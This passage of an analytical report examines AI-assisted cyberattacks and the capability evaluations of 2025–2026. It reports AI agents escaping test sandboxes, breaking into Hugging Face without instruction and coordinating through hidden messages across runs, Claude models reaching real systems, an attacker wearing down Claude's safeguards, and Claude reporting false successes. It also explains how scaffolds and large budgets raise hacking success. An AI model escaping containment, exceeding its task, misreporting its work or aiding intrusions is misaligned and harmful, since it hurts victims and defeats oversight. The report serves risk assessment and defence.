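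Those two models and Opus 4.1, released in August, were the newest that GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 could have used. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, about two weeks after it detected GTG-1002. It worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test Sonnet 4.5 on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an attacker must cross to reach valuable data. CyberScoop reported that Sonnet 4.5 consistently beat Sonnet 4 on these ranges, but that Anthropic still saw "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous operations from beginning to end.

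This seems hard to reconcile with GTG-1002, in which an older Claude model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. One reason for the difference is that most of GTG-1002's break-ins failed. The other is probably that the model did not have to keep track of the whole plan. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later estimated that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, which is far too short for an entire intrusion. But a model that loses track of a long attack can still carry out most of the steps if software and people keep it on course, as GTG-1002's scaffold and operators did.

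### The claim that capability had doubled in six months

When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, it wrote that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) and is based on 37 of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% (about 13) and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% (about 28).

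A success rate on puzzles is a narrow measure of "capability", and it can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%. Claude reached that limit within months. *Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's published results on a 35-challenge version of the benchmark, lists 89% for Opus 4.5 on a single attempt and 100% for Opus 4.6. The benchmark can no longer measure further improvement.

The doubling also overstates how much the attackers' model had improved, because GTG-1002 could not have used Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1 did with ten. TakeoverBench, which tracks such scores, lists 55% for Sonnet 4.5. If that is its single-attempt score, Opus 4.1 solved less than 55% of the challenges with ten attempts at each, which is at most about one and a half times Sonnet 3.7's score.

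Anthropic also did not publish the figure as a forecast. The post is dated 3 October 2025, after the company had spent ten days investigating the GTG-1002 campaign, so it can't show what Anthropic expected beforehand. The post does not mention the campaign, and the people who wrote it may not have known about it.

Anthropic was right that hacking ability was improving fast. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a separate analysis of five sets of tasks, estimated a doubling time of about five months.

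Anthropic's comment about the speed of change "at scale" suggests that attackers' adoption of the models surprised it more than the models' ability. This is plausible, since nobody can predict from a puzzle score when somebody will build a scaffold and use it against 30 organisations. But Anthropic wrote this after the event, and a developer would rather say that it foresaw an ability than that its tests missed it. The "critical gap" it reported in September also suggests that it had not expected Claude to carry out so much of a real operation.

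### Same model, different scaffold

If the scaffold made the difference in GTG-1002, changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed should have a large effect. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines and attacked each one with Sonnet 4 in two scaffolds.

In the simpler scaffold, Sonnet 4 wrote its own commands, following a prompt prepared with help from an expert at a leading AI developer. In the other, called Incalmo, it only chose high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it. Specialised programs carried out the tasks, while other software recorded what they found and suggested possible routes. Sonnet 4 had five tries at each network with each scaffold, and 75 minutes per try.

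| Result with Sonnet 4 | Simple scaffold | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where at least one try reached a valuable machine or file | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where all five tries did | 0 | 28 |
| Largest share of the valuable targets taken in any network | 24% | 100% |

The scaffold mattered more than the model. Across ten of the networks, small models using Incalmo generally did better than large ones using the simple scaffold. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

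Only part of this was latent ability in Sonnet 4, though. Most of Incalmo's specialised programs did not use a language model, but contained expert knowledge that the researchers had written into them, including ready-made ways to exploit known flaws. When the researchers had Sonnet 3.5 do all of those programs' work as well as the planning, it failed in all three networks they tried, though it could handle several of the jobs when they replaced only one program at a time. When they removed the high-level tasks and left the models to work with small individual actions, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks. The experiment brought out the models' ability to plan an attack, which they could not use while they also had to get every command right.

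The test networks were also easier than real ones. They contained only publicly known flaws and had no defenders. Anthropic has noted that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind. An attacker would need to add other tools for a real network.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how a scaffold can help so much without improving the model at any single step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and one mistake ends the attempt. The model will complete the attack 3.4% of the time (0.9^32). Three attempts from the beginning raise its chance to about 10%. Now suppose a scaffold saves the model's progress after every eight steps and allows three tries at each group of eight. The model has a 43% chance of completing a group in one try and about an 82% chance in three, so it completes all four groups about 44% of the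 time. An operator who catches mistakes between phases, as GTG-1002's did, would have a similar effect.

Better models need less of this help. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 4.5 could get through a minority of networks of the same kind using only standard tools.

Attackers can also let a model improve its own scaffold. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to improve an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on a small budget, using 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The model initially scored 58% with one attempt. The methods tested were repeated attempts, longer attempts, extra training on the model's own successes, and having the model rewrite its prompts or its workflow. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, raising the score to above 80% for less than $36 of computing.

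Most developers' tests did not let the model revise its prompt or workflow between tries. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Several allowed many tries at each task, up to 30 for Claude, but none allowed such revisions.

The gain would be smaller in many real attacks, because a company may lock an account or call in its security team after a failed attempt, whereas a puzzle can be reset. Wei and colleagues therefore separate out cases where the attacker gets only one try. A criminal with a long list of possible victims is somewhere in between, because each new company offers another first try.

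### Same model, larger budget

Computing budgets have a similar effect. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with Irregular in which models could use far more tokens than evaluators normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onward used the extra budget much better than older ones did. Attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even a criminal with little money could afford them.

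AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, expressed the effect of a higher token limit in working time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours to 14. The lower limit lets AISI compare models over several years, but treating the result as the most the models can do would greatly underestimate them.

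Anthropic had seen the same pattern in 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced them in 28.9% of programs under a spending limit of $2 each. With 30 attempts, at a total cost of about $45, it reproduced them in 66.7%. The share of projects in which it found a new flaw rose from 5% to over 33%.

Token budgets probably explain less of GTG-1002 than the scaffold does, because models of that generation gained less from extra tokens. Budgets matter more for the 2026 cases, where the models were newer and some attackers had stolen API keys.

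### Tests of the 2026 models

By spring 2026, a model could complete an attack across a whole simulated network without a specialised toolkit. AISI's test range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
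|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview. The Opus 5 result comes from its system card, as quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 44% to 97% for eight. But the difference between Opus 4.6, which never finished, and the newer models is clear.

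AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. AISI was cautious about claiming more because the test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started inside the network, so it didn't have to break in.

*AgentCyberRange*, an open benchmark published in June 2026, reports less flattering results. Leading systems completed a substantial share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied a lot between runs, they struggled with long sequences of steps after a break-in, and they left warning signs that defenders could notice. Differences in budgets and scaffolds may explain some of the disagreement with AISI. Different tests can also favour different abilities. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* observes that a model may do well on separate tasks but fail to combine them.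 Irregular argues that testing tasks separately therefore underestimates risk, but tests that miss this failure would overestimate what a model can do alone.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 that used a 32-step corporate network. The paper concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into weakly defended companies. If so, some attackers can now get this ability from a model whose developer cannot see or stop them.

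### Whether misusers outran the tests

The table pairs the main cases with the most relevant test results. Its last column draws on the four explanations for a surprising case: better elicitation, a mismatched test, an ability that was already known, and human skill.

| Case | Model version | Earlier test result | Work obtained | Best explanation of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-linked groups, February 2024 | GPT-4 in OpenAI's comparison | Little beyond public tools | Research, translation, basic coding | No gap |
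| GTG-2002, August 2025 | Not named | Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 puzzles but lost track of long plans | Help at every stage of data theft | A skilled human directed the work |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Not named | As above, but much better results in specialised scaffolds | Most steps of break-ins at a handful of organisations | Better elicitation, with skilled operators |
| GTG-50014 and GTG-50029, September 2026 | Family only | Half of a 32-step attack for Opus 4.6, most runs completed for Opus 5 | Long stretches of attacks with little supervision | Known ability, if the model was recent |
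| GTG-10007's new flaws, September 2026 | Family only | Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in a third of projects | Several unknown flaws in a security product | Known ability |

There is no clear case of attackers getting something from a model that every earlier test had missed. GTG-1002 came closest. It got considerably more sustained work out of Claude than standard tests of the Claude models then available, but not considerably more than the best scaffold experiments. Work that Singer and colleagues first posted in January 2025, eight months before Anthropic detected the campaign, had already shown that a model that failed at network attacks could succeed with a good scaffold. In their later experiments, Sonnet 4 needed no operator.

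That comparison is somewhat unfair to the attackers. Incalmo came with exploits for the flaws in its test networks, whereas Claude wrote some of its own for GTG-1002. The group's victims were also real organisations that presumably had some defences. The case therefore added evidence that an ability seen on simulated networks carried over to at least a few real ones.

Knowing which model version GTG-1002 used could change the assessment of its results. If the group used Opus 4.1, the results fit what testers knew about scaffolds. With a much weaker model, the gap between those results and the controlled tests would be larger, and the group's scaffold would be more remarkable.

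What the September 2026 cases show depends even more on the model version. Opus 5 completed AISI's range in eight of ten runs, so an attack it ran with little supervision in August 2026 would be unsurprising, and would mainly be evidence about Anthropic's safeguards. If the same attack used Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps on average, the attackers would have needed a better scaffold, an easier target or more human help than Anthropic's account suggests.

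GTG-10007 is the easiest of the newer cases to compare with earlier test results. Anthropic had reported in October 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 could find new flaws in real software if given enough attempts. The group's target, a major security product, was probably harder than many of the projects in that test, but the group also benefited from months of further model progress and had its own laboratory.

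Testers can use better scaffolds and higher token limits too. By 2026, AISI was testing models with 100 million tokens and had seen them complete attacks that earlier limits would have cut short. Testers who allow that many tokens will usually see an ability before criminals do. A developer that relies on low token limits or simple scaffolds is more likely to be surprised by what criminals do with its models.

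### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The best evidence of autonomous hacking against a real company comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The main one was an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol.

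OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. Agents that were stuck on their tasks exploited previously unknown flaws to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers, although no person had told them to attack it. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. By 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters.

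This record is better evidence about autonomy than that of any misuse case, because investigators did not have to separate the models' work from a skilled criminal's, and OpenAI had logs of the agents' actions and reasoning. Hugging Face, the victim, also found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. *A big week for AI denialism*, in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, called it the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

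But the incident does not show what one agent could do in one ordinary attempt, because most of the activity came from agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. These agents also left messages for one another in a shared software store, which let them divide the work and build on discoveries from runs that were supposed to be separate. An evaluator who scored each run by itself would have missed this combined ability. Sperisen and colleagues saw a simpler version in their own tests, when one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target.

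How likely the models are to attack is a separate question from whether they can. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT, whereas a criminal would be trying to increase that tendency.

On 30 July, Anthropic also reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later disclosed a fourth. It explained in September that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Because the targets were real, the incidents partly answer the objection that success on simulated networks might not carry over to real ones. They provide little evidence of how the models would perform against a company that was expecting an attack.

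In these incidents, testers found that the models could hack autonomously but failed to contain the models. This makes it hard to argue that autonomous hacking in 2026 depended on criminals finding abilities that developers' own tests could not reveal. Onyxdigital similarly argues that the published scores were correct but that nobody had used them to decide how securely to isolate the models during testing.

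### Effects on ratings and tests

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous abilities. Four months earlier, it had reported that threat actors were not gaining new offensive capability from its models. The newer model may simply have been better, but the misuse cases had shown no sign of the change.

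In September 2026, OpenAI gave its Astra model the top rating, "Critical", for the first time. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

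That argument includes no misuse cases, and Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Platformer reported that some AI safety experts thought the break-in itself showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI waited for further tests of Astra before making the designation.

The break-in affected OpenAI's tests and rules. The company created a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test measures whether a model stays within its task, so it addresses a different gap in testing from those that misuse cases might reveal. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and began monitoring models' reasoning during tests like the one that had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety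 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and it also cited Astra's abilities.

Misuse cases have had a clearer effect on Anthropic's research and monitoring than on its ratings. In October 2025 the company cited the GTG-2002 extortion case and an espionage operation, alongside test results, as reasons to believe AI had reached a turning point in hacking. It had assigned researchers to improve Claude's ability to find and repair flaws, so that defenders would benefit too. After GTG-1002, it expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers for malicious activity.

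Neither developer appears to have changed a capability rating because of a misuse case. That is reasonable if the cases showed only what tests had already found, but it also means nobody has publicly used the most informative part of the record. Anthropic, for example, has not said whether it has rerun its tests with GTG-1002's scaffold.

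## What outsiders have confirmed, disputed or found first

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's tests with GTG-1002's scaffold, because Anthropic has the records. But victims and security firms can often see that an attack happened, and researchers who have followed a group for years may recognise its work. The hardest part of a developer's account to check is how much the model did, since a victim's computer usually shows the same traces whether a person or a model chose each command.

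The table rates the evidence from outside the developer in five cases.

| Case | That it happened | Who did it | How much the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked use of OpenAI's models, 2024 | Good, but from a business partner | Good, but from a business partner | Types of request only |
| Hotel Wi-Fi attacks, 2026 | Very good | Russian state, but firms name different agencies | A general statement |
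| Russian influence work in the Central African Republic, 2026 | Good | Good | None |
| Theft of Mexican government data, 2025–26 | Good overall, though two alleged victims dispute it | Unknown | Good |
| Theft of passwords and other credentials by AI agents, 2026 | Good | A criminal, not named | Partial |

### Microsoft's two reports

OpenAI published its February 2024 account of five state-linked groups on the same day as Microsoft's companion report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors. It collected activity from servers and accounts it already associated with the groups, then passed its findings to OpenAI. Identifying the groups therefore didn't depend on ChatGPT's logs alone.

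Microsoft added little about what the models could do. It listed the types of help that each group wanted and, like OpenAI, had seen no particularly novel attacks. It also said that a model refused one Chinese group's request for potentially malicious code. Microsoft was not a disinterested source, because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI (Bajak, 2024, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*) and the two companies had done the research together.

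Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks is a better check, because other firms had seen the attacks too. In July, Microsoft (2026) described intruders who had taken over guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries. They redirected guests to fake pages that stole their logins or infected their computers. The security firm ReliaQuest had published its own findings eight days earlier. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) relayed researchers' reports of attacks in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. By the time Anthropic described the same operation in September as part of GTG-20006, there was little doubt that the attacks had happened.

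Microsoft had not worked out how the intruders first got in, but it suspected that they had access to a service that several venues shared. Anthropic reported that the intruders had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which fits Microsoft's suspicion. The match makes both accounts more credible, but Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so some of the agreement may come from shared evidence.

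Investigators agree less about who was responsible. Microsoft blamed a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft believes the two groups share tactics but operate independently. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. If that reporting includes Microsoft's, Anthropic's attribution isn't fully independent.

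Microsoft wrote only that the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations, and did not name a model or quantify that portion. It found unusually full and consistent comments in one password-stealing program, and took this as a sign that AI might have helped to write it.

That falls well short of confirming Anthropic's main claim about autonomy, that AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product flagged it. Microsoft did see the group revise one of its programs rapidly, which fits that claim, but a well-staffed team of programmers could have done the same.

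### Two invoices for AI subscriptions

In the Central African Republic, outsiders found the user before either developer reported the case. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence networks, obtained two invoices from April and May 2026, one for ChatGPT and one for Claude, each for a little over €20. The email addresses on them led to a coordinator for Politology, an influence network that the SVR now controls. The project contacted both companies and described their responses in *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts used mainly to translate and summarise press coverage, and suspended the accounts. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating.

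Two months later, Anthropic published the case as GTG-04001 and credited the tip. It had found much more serious use in its logs. The user relied on Claude for a radio station's daily output, including scripts with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, recommended which staff to dismiss, and helped forge government documents. It refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces to act against them. Anthropic put the operation in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale because the material aired on FM radio and local news outlets carried it.

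There is strong outside evidence of who was behind this. Besides the invoices, the investigators had 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), which draws on the leak, states that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. But an invoice shows only that somebody paid for a model. A listener in Bangui couldn't tell whether Claude had written a script, especially since the user had told Claude to remove the usual signs of AI writing.

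When a model's output has been published, outsiders can sometimes check part of the developer's claim. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's output exactly. Anyone can confirm that the post exists, but only Anthropic can show that Claude wrote the text first.

All Eyes on Wagner argues that tasks such as summaries and translations are unlikely to trigger safeguards. This would explain why OpenAI had not caught the accounts. The explanation is weaker for Claude, because forged ministry documents should be easier to recognise as misuse than press summaries.

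### The Mexican government breach

The best outside evidence of how much a model did comes from conversations that an attacker left exposed online. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was looking for traces of hackers when it found the material, which included long exchanges with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacks began in December 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

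Anthropic confirmed an important part of Gambit's findings. After investigating, it banned the accounts and acknowledged that the user had kept trying until Claude's safeguards failed. Developers have little reason to invent such an admission. Anthropic also said Claude had still refused some requests after the attacks began.

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that Gambit also counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Anthropic has not published such counts for GTG-1002.

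The attacker in Mexico sent about 32 prompts per session, and each led to about five commands. If each prompt counts as a human step and each command as a model step, the model took 5,317 of 6,405 steps, or 83%. That is within the 80 to 90% that Anthropic estimated for GTG-1002. The attacker still sent more than a thousand prompts, so an AI share in that range is compatible with fairly close human direction.

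The prompts varied in importance, however. Some may have been brief approvals, while at least one contained a detailed playbook for the attack. Claude did some of the planning too. Gambit says Claude wrote reports telling the attacker which internal targets to attack next and which passwords to use. The attacker also asked Claude which other agencies might hold identity records, so Claude may have suggested some of the targets.

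Gambit asked a second firm, Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, to examine evidence from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and developed the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models handled analysis. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* contrasts this recovered evidence with GTG-1002, which only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected.

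Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* also addresses uplift. It concludes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, and that AI supplied that knowledge. But OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records only an attempt to breach those systems, after the attacker had compromised the utility's ordinary computers. The AI evidently provided enough knowledge to identify the control systems as a target. It is unknown whether it could have helped the attacker operate them.

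Some of the organisations involved dispute Gambit's account. Mexico's national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. They may be right, or they may not have noticed a breach. The conversations alone can't settle this, because Claude sometimes reports successes that did not happen. Stolen files that could be traced to those two institutions would be much better evidence.

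OpenAI and Gambit also disagreed about the role of OpenAI's models. Gambit said that ChatGPT had advised the hacker on how to move through networks, whereas OpenAI said that its tools had refused to comply with the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Both statements could be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but answered others that looked harmless.

Accounts differ even on the number of attackers. Gambit describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. The difference affects estimates of how much AI helped, since breaching nine agencies would be more surprising for one person than for a group.

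### What incident responders can see

Google develops the Gemini models, but it also owns Mandiant, which organisations call in after a break-in, so it can study attacks that used other companies' models. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* says that in early 2025 state-sponsored groups used AI mainly to work faster and largely failed to gain new offensive abilities. Over the following months, attackers moved toward more autonomous methods.

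Google's reports agree with OpenAI's findings from 2025 and with the direction of Anthropic's cases. In November 2025, the month Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using malware with built-in AI in active operations. But its report on the last quarter of that year still emphasised productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. Google is a competitor with its own data and saw the same trend as Anthropic, so the trend is unlikely to come only from Anthropic's choice of cases. The Google reports also suggest that autonomous attacks had not displaced simpler uses by the end of 2025.

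Incident responders can sometimes recover the instructions that an attacker gave to AI agents. In the 2026 case in which an intruder built a system for stealing credentials in under six hours, the intruder gave the agents written playbooks for managing scans and dealing with errors, CyberInsider reports. Such files show how much of the work the intruder planned in advance, but not how often the intruder stepped in once the agents were running.

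The OECD's entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the attacks in Google's report as having minimal human involvement. It is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

A model's role is easiest to verify when the malware contains the instructions it sends to the model. The security firm ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back the next tap or swipe. Researchers with a copy of the program can read its instructions without Google's help. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that the malware's operators could give it goals beyond the one ESET had described, which was to keep the program from being closed. The evidence that Gemini chooses the steps is excellent, but each step is very simple.

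Amazon's evidence is strongest on scale. Its researchers reported in February 2026 that a small group using widely available AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) in dozens of countries. Outsiders can count compromised devices without access to anyone's conversations with a model, but the count can't show how many of the break-ins an ordinary script could have achieved.

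### What the missed cases imply

The Mexican breach and the Central African operation show that serious misuse can continue until somebody outside the company finds it. Both discoveries depended on luck, because more careful users would not have left the evidence that exposed them. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* says that researchers learned of the Mexican campaign only after recovering material from the attacker's servers. The discovery of the Central African operation began with two leaked invoices.

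Developers also leave out some cases they know about. The hacking section of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onward, but doesn't include the Mexican breach, perhaps because that case was already public. Still, anyone who relied only on Anthropic's reports would miss one of the most serious known examples of hacking with Claude.

Researchers can use cases found by outsiders to estimate how many operations a developer missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two separate samples. Suppose outsiders expose 20 operations that used a company's model, and the company had already caught five of them. This suggests that the company catches about a quarter of such operations. If it had caught 50 in total, there would be about 200 operations overall. The company and the outsiders would have found 65 different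 ones between them, leaving about 135 undiscovered.

The estimate of missed cases will be too low if outsiders mostly find careless attackers, whom the company also catches easily, and too high if they mostly publish cases that the company missed. For the estimate to work, the company must also count only the cases it had caught before any tip arrived.

Too few cases are public to apply this method to Claude. Neither the Mexican nor the Central African account indicates that Anthropic had caught the user before outsiders contacted it. But a company that catches half of such users would miss two randomly chosen ones 25% of the time, and even a company that catches 78% would miss both about 5% of the time. Developers could make the method useful by stating, for each case that outsiders expose, when they had first flagged the accounts.

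In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) called developers' threat reports a "brief window" because he expected threat actors to be running models on their own computers by the following year, where developers could not see them. As a general prediction, this was too early. In 2026 attackers were still stealing keys to use Claude, which suggests that many preferred it to the models they could run themselves. But if capable attackers do switch, developers will see fewer of them even as the total grows.

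### Interests on every side

The company that publishes a report chooses the cases, holds the logs and may gain commercially and politically from the conclusion. An alarming case can support regulation the company favours, and a reassuring one can make regulation seem unnecessary. Because critics can call either conclusion convenient, a company's motives are a reason to check its claims but not evidence that they are false.

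The outsiders have interests too. Gambit published its Mexican findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, the kind of target it warned about. In 2024, Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, criticised Microsoft for selling defensive tools for a problem it was helping to create. The Mexican case is more convincing than most because organisations with different interests support different parts of it. Gambit found the conversations, Dragos examined some of the files, and Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed.

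Developers can reply that disclosure also embarrasses them. This is a fair point about cases they discovered themselves and could have kept quiet, but it applies less to the Mexican breach, which Gambit was going to publish anyway. A company that discloses a case can also leave out the most embarrassing details.

Developers can also reply that full logs would expose victims and teach attackers. Publishing the Mexican conversations in full would have been reckless, because they covered weaknesses in government networks and the passwords to particular systems. But this doesn't justify withholding totals, since Gambit's counts of prompts, commands and sessions identify no victim and would not help anyone break into anything. Anthropic could release the same three counts for GTG-1002.

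### Access and duties to report

In 2024, Microsoft promised to notify other AI providers when it found threat actors using their models, and to share data so that they could verify its findings. The hotel investigation shows that competing companies now cooperate in this way. This helps them catch attackers who use several models, but it also makes agreement between their reports weaker evidence, because companies that pool their findings before publication are no longer reporting independently.

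AI companies also began placing outside evaluators inside their organisations in late 2026. How much these evaluators can confirm about threat-intelligence reports depends on whether they are allowed to examine misuse data. Someone who can test only the models and safeguards can't check how much work Claude did for GTG-1002. With access to the logs, an evaluator could count the operators' messages and corrections. They could also compare published cases with a random sample of unpublished ones to see how unusual the published cases are.

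The law requires developers to report only some misuse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The definition of these incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, with thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a large theft of personal records could easily fall outside it.

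The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their most capable models after release and to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies must also describe how the model was involved, the part of a case that outsiders find hardest to check. But these reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish them.
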